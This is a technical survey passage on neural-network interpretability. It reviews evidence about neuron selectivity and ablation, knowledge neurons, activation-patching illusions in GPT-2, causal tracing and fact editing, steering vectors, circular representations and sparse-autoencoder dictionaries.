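In transformers, sentiment looks more like a direction that many neurons contribute to. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes such a direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 small. A few neurons write along it much more strongly than the rest. One seems to respond to phrases like "on the other hand" after something negative, and another to negative words that follow a contraction of "not".

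### Selective units and ablation

If interpretable neurons do the important work in a network, removing them should hurt more than removing others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

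Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all the other classes. The result is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and measured the damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a larger network for small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they also found no sign that selective units mattered more. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that interpreting neurons by the inputs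 that activate them most might mislead researchers. They had tested only selectivity for classes, and noted that selectivity for simpler properties might behave differently.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found the same weak link with overall accuracy but argued that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point drop in one lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

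This was typical of the layer. For more than half of its units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and removing more selective units did more of this class-specific damage. The classes damaged also tended to match the unit's label. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also hurt fountains and hot springs. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's overlap with labelled concepts, which class its removal would damage most. It was right 38.67% of the time on networks not used in training, far better than guessing among 365 classes.

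The largest of 365 drops will usually be above zero by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this well by rotating the layer's axes at random, as in *Network Dissection*, and removing random directions instead of units. Removing these directions did less damage to their worst-affected class than removing real units did. The units therefore differed from random directions in their effects as well as in how they looked.

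But no single unit accounted for all of the accuracy on a class. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40.

The 2020 study of image networks that Hu and colleagues cite, led by the first author of *Network Dissection*, supports the same conclusion. When researchers ablated or activated labelled units in a classifier and an image generator, the output changed as expected from the labels.

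Ablation can't show whether a network has to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the training objective that penalised selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and in some cases learning it impaired them. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that ablating single units can be misleading when other units carry the same information. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity does matter for learning in the first few passes through the training data. These results are compatible, because a trained network can rely on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even if a different training run could have produced an equally good network without one.

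Averages cause the same difficulty in language models. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports on a model with 250,880 MLP neurons. Removing a single neuron changed the average loss on the model's written reasoning by a median of 0.000024, while a sham change the size of a rounding error changed it by 0.0001. Rankings of single neurons from two separate halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.059, compared with 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons.

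This is a good reason not to rank single neurons by their effect on average loss, but it doesn't show that they are unimportant everywhere. If removing a neuron adds 0.5 to the loss on one token in 20,000, the average rises by only 0.000025. Like the bed unit, that neuron could still matter a great deal in the right context.

Some groups of neurons matter even on average. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) examined 2,672 of the 36,864 MLP neurons in the small model Pythia-160M. They were chosen because they matched neurons in GPT-2, which was trained separately. Zeroing them hurt Pythia-160M's text prediction much more than zeroing the same number of other neurons from the same layers.

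### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, re-examined the practice of labelling neurons by their top examples in the language model BERT. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 suggested a different clear meaning in each of three datasets. In questions from the website Quora, the top examples were about the meanings of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In sentences from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

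To see how common this was, annotators looked for shared patterns in lists of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the lists of randomly chosen sentences. A neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mostly to geometry. BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The datasets also occupy different regions, so each has a different cluster at its edge. The annotators also contributed, since some reported patterns almost three times as often as others. The same geometry may explain why random directions looked meaningful in 2013.

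Some neurons did show consistent meaning across datasets. The researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance.

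The "neurons" in this study are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector for a marker token at the start of the sentence, not neurons inside an MLP, though people often cite the study as evidence against neurons. Like the coordinates of the residual stream, they don't each pass through a nonlinearity that would set them apart from other directions, so there was little reason to expect them to beat random ones. The study therefore doesn't contradict *Network Dissection*, which examined units that do pass through a nonlinearity one at a time.

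The warning about labels still applies to MLP neurons. A label based on a narrow set of examples can be roughly right but too specific. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, mentions a neuron labeled "horse racing". When researchers generated new contexts for it, they found that it responded to racing in general.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, did study MLP neurons, and they chose them by causal effect instead of top examples. They gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as one asking for the capital of Ireland, and looked for neurons that raised the probability of the right answer. Their score for a neuron with activation a is

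score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt

where P is the probability of the right answer as a function of this one neuron's activation, and P′ is its slope. In words, they raise the neuron from zero to its actual value in small steps and add up the effect. The integral works out to P(a) − P(0), so apart from the approximation error of using 20 steps, the score is just the probability that the model would lose if someone zeroed the neuron.

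They kept the neurons that scored highly on many phrasings of the same fact, which left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. This average is weak evidence of how concentrated a fact is, because they adjusted the cutoff until the average fell between two and five.

Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen for high activation lowered it by only 1.47%. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dai and colleagues had selected the first group for what is effectively their ablation effect. Other results don't have this problem. On sentences collected from the web, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the sentence mentioned both parts of the fact and 0.019 when it mentioned only the first. Facts about different relations shared almost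 no neurons. When the researchers erased 20 neurons associated with places of birth, a measure of the model's error on that relation roughly doubled, while its error on other relations rose by 1.1%.

The neurons therefore have a fairly specific effect. But a 29% loss is weak support for the stronger claim that they store the fact, because most of the original probability remains.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing about four neurons per fact. The new answer became the model's top prediction 34.4% of the time, compared with 0% when they edited random neurons. But they made the edit by subtracting the old answer's word vector from each neuron's output vector and adding eight times the new answer's vector. This could change the answer through any neuron that is active on the prompt and has a path to the output, even if it had not stored the old fact.

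In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar and found one neuron in BERT shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing such a neuron shifted the probabilities of singular and plural words, much as suppressing knowledge neurons shifts the probabilities of answers. For both facts and grammar, the interventions changed the probabilities but had only a limited effect on which word the model predicted. The search also picked up superficial cues, such as how often words occur together.

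A network could have neurons for both grammar and facts, so finding grammar neurons doesn't by itself refute the claim about facts. But it shows that the search finds neurons that affect word choice, and that calling this "knowledge" is an interpretation researchers add afterward.

Niu and colleagues therefore asked what else should change if an edit really alters knowledge. An edit that makes a model name Rome as Canada's capital should also make it name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. An edit that teaches it something about toothache should also apply to tooth pain. They tested ROME, a related method that edits an MLP's weight matrix instead of single neurons, and it failed both tests. They concluded that MLPs store patterns for producing words, which don't amount to knowledge. Dai and colleagues had left open whether a model can use the stored facts in other ways, such as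 in reasoning.

### Explanations written by language models

In 2023 Bills and colleagues had a language model write explanations of another model's neurons, a method researchers now also use for dictionary latents. According to Niu and colleagues, Bills's team stated that the method explains correlations, not mechanisms.

Huang and colleagues tested the explanations later that year. Even those with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and interventions based on them had little or no causal effect. Many of the explanations were therefore unreliable even as descriptions of when a neuron is active. To catch such errors, researchers have to test explanations on a wider range of text, including text that should not activate the neuron.

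### Removing part of a neuron's range

In most of these cases, researchers removed a whole neuron to test a claim about one concept, even though the neuron might respond to several. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose a more selective method called NeuronLens. They observed that a neuron's values on examples of one concept tend to form a bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts are often centered on different values. NeuronLens sets a neuron to zero only when its value falls within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for the concept being tested.

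In GPT-2, on a task that sorts articles into 14 categories, removing whole neurons lowered accuracy by 81 points on the target category and 15.4 points on the others. Removing only the ranges lowered it by 78 and 1.5 points. Removing ranges also did less harm to general ability. On Wikipedia text, Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 7.0 to 12.8 when the researchers removed whole neurons for a news topic, and from 7.0 to 8.0 when they removed ranges instead.

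Ranges had a much smaller advantage on some tasks. When Haider and colleagues targeted one news topic in Llama, accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points with whole neurons and by 48 with ranges. These experiments also don't test single neurons. The researchers altered 30% of the units at once in Llama and 50% in GPT-2 and BERT, and the units were coordinates of a layer's output vector, like those in the study of BERT.

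Zeroing only a range of a unit's values works well when the unit's value is a good guide to which concept is present. Suppose a unit's values average 2 on sports articles and 0 on business articles, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each, and the range for sports is 0.75 to 3.25. Zeroing the whole unit affects every business article, but zeroing only that range affects about 7% of them. If the business average were 1, zeroing the range would affect about 69%. The method is a useful editing technique, and it supports the idea that one unit can carry information about several concepts, but it doesn't show that later layers treat the ranges separately.

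### Where the inferences failed

The failures fall at different steps, and in each case a narrower claim survived:

| Original claim | Step that failed | What held |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons are no more meaningful than random directions | Judging a whole unit by its top images | Top images along random directions do look alike |
| One neuron holds almost all of a model's information about sentiment | Treating a sufficient predictor as the sole store | The neuron predicts sentiment and steers the text |
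| Selective units are no more important than others | Measuring importance only by overall performance | Selectivity says little about a unit's effect on overall accuracy |
| A BERT coordinate stands for the pattern in its top sentences | Drawing a label from the top examples of one dataset | A few associations with words hold across datasets |
| A handful of neurons store a fact | Treating a local effect on an answer as storage of knowledge | The neurons change the answer's probability fairly selectively |
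| A written explanation tells us what a neuron does | Inferring an effect from a description of activity | Bills and colleagues' own, weaker claim was only about correlations |

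## Which claims about directions did later tests weaken, and which held?

Many of the disputed claims about neurons were based on when a neuron is active. Claims about directions usually have better evidence, because researchers change the activations along a direction and check whether the output changes as expected. But a layer has infinitely many directions and only a fixed list of neurons, so someone who searches for a direction that changes the answer will often find one, even in a place the model doesn't normally use for the task.

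### A patch can open a route that the model doesn't use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input x into three activations, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. Only h3 carries the input to the output. The output doesn't depend on h1, and although it does depend on h2, they call h2 dormant because it is zero on every input.

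Suppose the base run has x = 1 and the source run has x = −1. The activations are then (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), and the outputs are 1 and −1. To patch along a direction v, a researcher replaces the base run's projection onto v with the source run's and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone:

patched = base + [(source − base) · v] v

If v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the difference between the runs, (−2, 0, −2), has a projection of −√2 onto v, so the patch adds (−1, −1, 0). The activations become (0, −1, 1) and the output is −1, the same as in the source run.

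| Patched part | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| All three | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output because this direction combines h1, which differs between the runs, with h2, which affects the output. The patch turns the difference in h1 into a change in h2, giving h2 a value that no input could produce. h3, the only component through which the input normally affects the output, keeps its value from the base run. A researcher who looked only at the output could not distinguish patching this direction from patching h3.

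Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion but acknowledge that it can be described another way. The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 2 and (1, 1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 2, so one could say that the network copies x to its output by three routes, two of which normally cancel.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

An MLP layer can contain many such directions. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output.

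Makelov and colleagues used unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere together and then John gives something to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 small does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name (here "John") came first or second in the original pair, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and had seemed to contribute very little.

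They looked for a direction in that MLP with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired. They trained the direction on one set of names and sentence templates, tested it on another, and measured the percentage drop in the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one. At 100%, the two names are equally likely on average, and above that the wrong name is more likely.

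| Patched part | Preference lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the layer 8 MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that three of the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

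Copying all of the MLP's activations slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name, but copying them along just one direction removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect depended on the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero, and patching that part alone did nothing. The small network behaves the same way. Using more dimensions didn't help. Copying a learned 100-dimensional subspace removed 62% of the preference, but only 17% after the researchers separated the parts that the matrix maps to zero from the rest.

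In the most convincing test, the researchers trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the model's preference even more than the original direction had. A random layer can't have learned anything about name order, so the direction's success depended on the layer's place in the network, not on what the layer had learned.

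They repeated the experiment on facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, with 40 pairs of facts covering eight relations. Patching along a learned direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think these directions reflect real facts about how networks respond.

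Wu and colleagues also raise a technical objection to the test that removes the ignored part of a direction. In the three-number example, changing h1 does not affect the output, and neither does moving along (0, −1, 2), because 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. The h3 direction lies partly along (0, −1, 2). Removing this ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector lowers the output only from 1 to 0.6, which is a fifth of the full effect. They conclude that the test would reject even the route that everyone agrees is real.

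That calculation leaves the shortened vector at a length of 0.45. If the researcher rescales it to length one, as the original code does, the patch has its full effect and the output is −1. Wu and colleagues mistakenly state in a footnote that rescaling makes the problem worse. But they are right that the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this example, even with rescaling. The output is a single number, so every direction that affects it becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5 after removal and rescaling, and the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too. A real MLP outputs hundreds of numbers, so different directions leave different remainders and the test can tell them apart.

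Wu and colleagues' broader objection doesn't depend on that arithmetic. A layer's activations vary with the input in many ways, and this variation can include combinations that don't affect the next matrix's output. Patching a whole component also copies variation that has no effect on later computation. They therefore expect such directions to be common and harmless. They would take a clear case in a real model as interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

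Makelov and colleagues concede part of this. Rotating the coordinates of the small network can make (1, 1, 0)/√2 the axis that carries the signal, with one of the other two axes disconnected and the other dormant. Calling h3 the real route in that network is therefore a choice of description. They defend the distinction in transformers, arguing that attention heads and MLPs do noticeably different jobs, so a rotation that mixed their activations would give a worse explanation.

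The two groups also disagree about the experiments. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, and regard this as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage change in log-odds can mislead, because a patch that lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the preference by about half without changing the answer. The warning is fair, but GPT-2's preference was much larger than the one in that example. It averaged about 3.5 in log-odds, or odds of 33 to 1, and losing 46.7% of that lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Four heads write the name-order signal and three read it, so a single component would rarely flip an answer.

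Their criticism of the facts experiment is stronger. The researchers trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce the source run's answer, and would probably fail on any other fact. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, although it confirms that a search can easily find a direction that changes one answer.

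Both groups find the name-order signal in the residual stream after layer 8. Wu and colleagues flipped about 70% of answers there, compared with 4% in the MLP. The two groups still disagree about whether two routes that normally cancel belong in an explanation of the model. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that they do, because random weights gave the same result and because the argument would imply that almost every MLP between two communicating components takes part. They admit they can't rule it out for any particular layer.

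### Directions that do more than the whole layer

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how often a learned direction has an effect that the model does not produce. For comparison, they patched the whole activation vector at the same place, which requires no training. They proved that if the output responds roughly in proportion to the change, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the three-number example, the parts contribute −2, +2 and −2, and the total is −2. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

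Training can find such a part. Their formula places the strongest direction in the small network halfway between the direction in which the runs differ and the direction that the output reads, up to sign. Patching along it changes the output from 1 to −3.16, whereas replacing all three activations changes it only to −1. Training that always rewards a larger effect will therefore favour this direction over h3.

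Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 90 tasks in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last activation vector before the output, directions that DAS found with its usual training objective had a larger effect than the whole vector in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The typical direction had between 1.64 and 3 times the whole vector's effect, depending on the model. When they trained DAS to match the whole vector's effect instead, the result was typically within 3% of it, so the excess came largely from the training objective.

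In six smaller models, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, it changed the output even though patching the whole vector had no significant effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. The median effect at these 4,300 places was 4% of the effect of switching the entire input, and nine in ten were below 43%. So the pattern that Makelov and colleagues described is common but usually weak.

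The effect often takes a different route, too. At those 4,300 places, keeping the attention patterns fixed removed 75% of the summed effect, so many of the directions evidently worked by making later heads attend to a position they would otherwise have mostly ignored.

These measurements weaken the inference that a direction with a larger effect matches the concept better. The benchmark paper CausalGym had ranked DAS above other methods and reported that it consistently finds the features with the greatest causal effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS's lead over patching the whole vector exceeded what the network produced at the same places. They leave open whether the extra effect is an illusion or hidden structure, because comparing effect sizes can't distinguish the two.

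### Finding a fact and editing it

If researchers know where a model stores a fact, that would seem to be the best place to change it. ROME, the editing method that Niu and colleagues tested, relies on this idea. It adds a small correction to the output matrix W of one MLP:

W′ = W + abᵀ

When the MLP's activations are x, the edited layer writes an extra vector a, multiplied by b · x. This is a rank-one edit, meaning that everything it adds lies along a single direction. ROME's designers chose the layer by causal tracing. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model loses the answer, restore the original activations at one place, and measure how much of the answer's probability comes back:

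tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noised) / (P_original − P_noised)

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better where the tracing effect is larger, using 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

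The correlation was weak partly because ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. A successful edit at layer 6 provides almost no evidence that the fact was stored there, because an edit at layer 17 would probably have succeeded too.

Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing predicted success on four other editing problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing did predict success when they made the problem resemble tracing, by requiring the edit to restore the correct answer to a sentence with a noised subject. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did.

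Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that every patch to an MLP's hidden activations along one direction has a matching rank-one weight edit, including patches that open an unused route. Patching the activations x along a direction v changes the MLP's output by a multiple of Wv, where W is the output matrix. Adding abᵀ to W has the same effect at that token if a equals that change and b · x = 1. The reverse holds approximately. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction. When they removed the part of the direction that W maps to zero, the success score fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success.

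So an edit may succeed in a layer that has nothing to do with the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a defect in the edit, because it is meant to change the model. But its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. An earlier method trained probes on the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B, selected the 16 that best distinguished true from false answers, and steered the model along a "truthful" direction in each. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked much better than steering 16 random heads, which looks like strong evidence that the selected heads are special.

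They then trained the best edit they could find at each set of heads. Edits at random heads often worked as well as edits at the selected ones, and about as well as edits trained at all heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these were equally effective, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so the probes may have picked up something about how the model ranks fixed answers. But the earlier gap between selected and random heads came largely from using a weak edit.

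Tracing has had mixed results since then. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the answer "Paris" for three sentences about the Eiffel Tower. The trace peaked at layer 16 for a sentence saying that the tower "is in the middle of" the city, at layer 12 for one beginning "You can find the Eiffel Tower", and at layer 20 for one calling it the city's most iconic structure. Three sentences are only an illustration, but the differences between them make it hard to say that this fact is stored in a single layer.

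Tracing results are more stable when averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied tracing to four models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four had an important early site in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, and a later one, mostly in attention, at the position of the answer. A gradient-based method and one that disabled MLPs also identified the early site. Tracing therefore still seems useful for finding the general region where models process a subject, but the evidence doesn't support using it to assign one fact to one layer or to choose where to edit.

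### Steering vectors across inputs

A steering vector should work on inputs other than the ones that produced it. It is often the difference between a model's average activations on examples with a behaviour and on examples without it. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested such vectors for dozens of behaviours in two chat models. They used multiple-choice questions in which one answer displayed the behaviour, and measured how fast the model's preference for that answer rose as they increased the vector's strength.

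The vector's effect varied greatly from question to question. For some behaviours, it had the opposite of the intended effect on a large share of the questions. An average can hide this. For example, if a vector raises the log-odds of an answer by 2 on 60% of questions and lowers them by 1 on the rest, the average effect is still +0.8.

Part of the variation came from superficial details, such as whether the relevant answer was labelled A or B. A vector that looked like a direction for a behaviour could therefore be acting partly on the answer's label. Vectors often still worked when the researchers changed the prompt, but for several behaviours, reasonable changes made them fail.

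Steering does work well for some purposes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) discusses a benchmark that steers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. Steering with a difference of averages in the residual stream scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while steering with dictionary latents scored 42.3, although the two methods used different layers. The paper adds that a unit can be useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of what it does in the model is wrong. Tan's results can reasonably be read the same way. They show limits on what a steering vector can do, but not whether the model uses the same direction when nobody steers it.

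### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some claims about directions fail because the concept needs more than one dimension. Days of the week are the standard example. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). A probe that reads only the first coordinate can't tell Tuesday from Sunday.

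A less obvious problem is that patching only one coordinate can produce the wrong day. Copying both coordinates from Friday into Tuesday gives Friday. Copying only the first gives (−0.90, 0.78), which lies outside the circle and is closest to Thursday. A researcher who measured only how far the model moved away from "Tuesday" would count this patch as a success.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found circles like this for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Moving the activations to another point on the circle changed the models' answers accordingly, so the position on the circle helps determine the answer. The researchers call a representation irreducible if it can't be split into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur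 together. A circle qualifies because its two coordinates constrain each other. On a circle of radius 1, if the first coordinate is 0.62, the second has to be 0.78 or −0.78.

This result weakens the claim that every concept has its own direction. Olah had separated that claim from the other half of the linear representation hypothesis, that concepts combine by adding their vectors. The result leaves that half intact, because a point on a circle can still be added to the vectors for other concepts. Researchers also first attributed refusal to a single direction, and later work found several.

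The problem of unused routes also appeared in the 100-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's MLP, so using a larger subspace doesn't remove it. A claim about a circle therefore needs the same kind of evidence as a claim about a line.

### The directions that held up

Claims that someone can read a concept along a direction have mostly survived later tests, partly because they are such limited claims. Tanyel and Ayvaz mention a 2026 experiment in which a probe could read the moral framing of a text from a pretrained model's activations. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that determined the model's moral judgments, and the framing had no measurable effect on those judgments. The activations do contain the framing, but that doesn't explain how the model judges.

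Directions that researchers choose without looking at the intervention's effect have also done fairly well. In the smaller models that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied, patching along a difference of averages had about 88% of the effect of patching the whole vector at the same places, summed over all tasks except the one with Mary and John. Nobody had trained these directions to change the output, so there was little reason to expect them to work through a route the model doesn't normally use. The experiments copied values between runs, so the result doesn't apply to steering, where the researcher chooses the strength.

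The name-order direction in GPT-2's residual stream is the best supported, because Makelov and colleagues checked both what writes it and what reads it. Among attention heads, only those in layers 7 and 8 already known to carry the signal wrote different values along it for the two name orders. They also calculated, without using the model's final answers, which direction in the stream would most strongly shift the later heads' attention from one name to the other. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one DAS had learned, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

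The location also helps, because everything that earlier layers contribute at the last token passes through the residual stream there, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP. Even so, the learned direction removed 140.7% of the model's preference, more than the 123.6% removed by patching the whole stream. Training had found approximately the right direction but had probably inflated the size of its effect.

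## Which claims about dictionary latents did later tests weaken, and which held?

Someone looking for a direction usually has a concept in mind already. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of thousands of latents at once, without anyone choosing the concepts. This made dictionaries attractive and encouraged the idea that their latents are the variables that the studied model uses to compute.

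### The case for latents

Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons in their one-layer transformer. One author rated how well an explanation fitted each of 162 units, without knowing which were neurons and which were latents. The examples covered each unit's whole range of activation, not just its strongest activations. A score above 8 meant a unit was quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Latents were scored separately for each part of their range, and their median score was 12.

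A language model also used the explanations to predict which next tokens a unit would make more likely. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Only one person did the rating, and the analysis left out 460 of the 4,096 latents because they never or almost never fired. The dictionary also had eight times as many latents as the layer had neurons, so each latent could cover a narrower range of text than a neuron, which makes it easier to describe.

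*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison on two image models, with 481 participants and 16,835 responses. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or dictionary element, then picked which of two new images also strongly activated it. They did consistently better with dictionary elements than with neurons, especially in deeper layers. The dictionaries came from non-negative matrix factorization, an older technique than the SAE, so the result supports dictionaries in general more than SAEs. Still, the claim that people find dictionary elements easier to recognise than neurons has held up well.

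Bricken and colleagues also found a latent that responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. When they removed the latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held the latent at its maximum, the model produced Arabic text. No single neuron matched it, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A dictionary for a second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, contained a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the original's. Bricken and colleagues had picked this latent and a few others because they were easy to analyse, so it shows what a good latent looks like but can't tell us how most latents behave.

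In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. Their best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held its activation far above the normal range, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge.

Like other steering results, this one showed that the latent's decoder vector can change behaviour in the way its label suggests, not that the model uses the latent as a variable. The Arabic ablation tests something closer to the model's ordinary behaviour, because it removed only as much of the vector as the dictionary had detected in real text.

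### Dictionaries of different sizes

If a dictionary lists the model's own variables, other dictionaries for the same activations should list them too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be split into smaller units).

Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by adding latents from a larger one. If the larger dictionary only described the same things in finer detail, adding a latent would make the reconstruction worse, because the same information would be counted twice. If adding a latent improved the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary had missed some information.

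Dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small contained latents of both kinds. Most latents that improved the reconstruction had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every decoder vector in the smaller dictionary. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) At each of four increases in dictionary size, from 768 latents up to 12,288, the larger dictionary contained such new latents.

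So a missing latent is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent a concept. The dictionaries also differ when they are the same size, which counts against a canonical list even though a large enough dictionary might eventually be complete.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared between runs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space and shouldn't be read as a universal list of the features the model uses.

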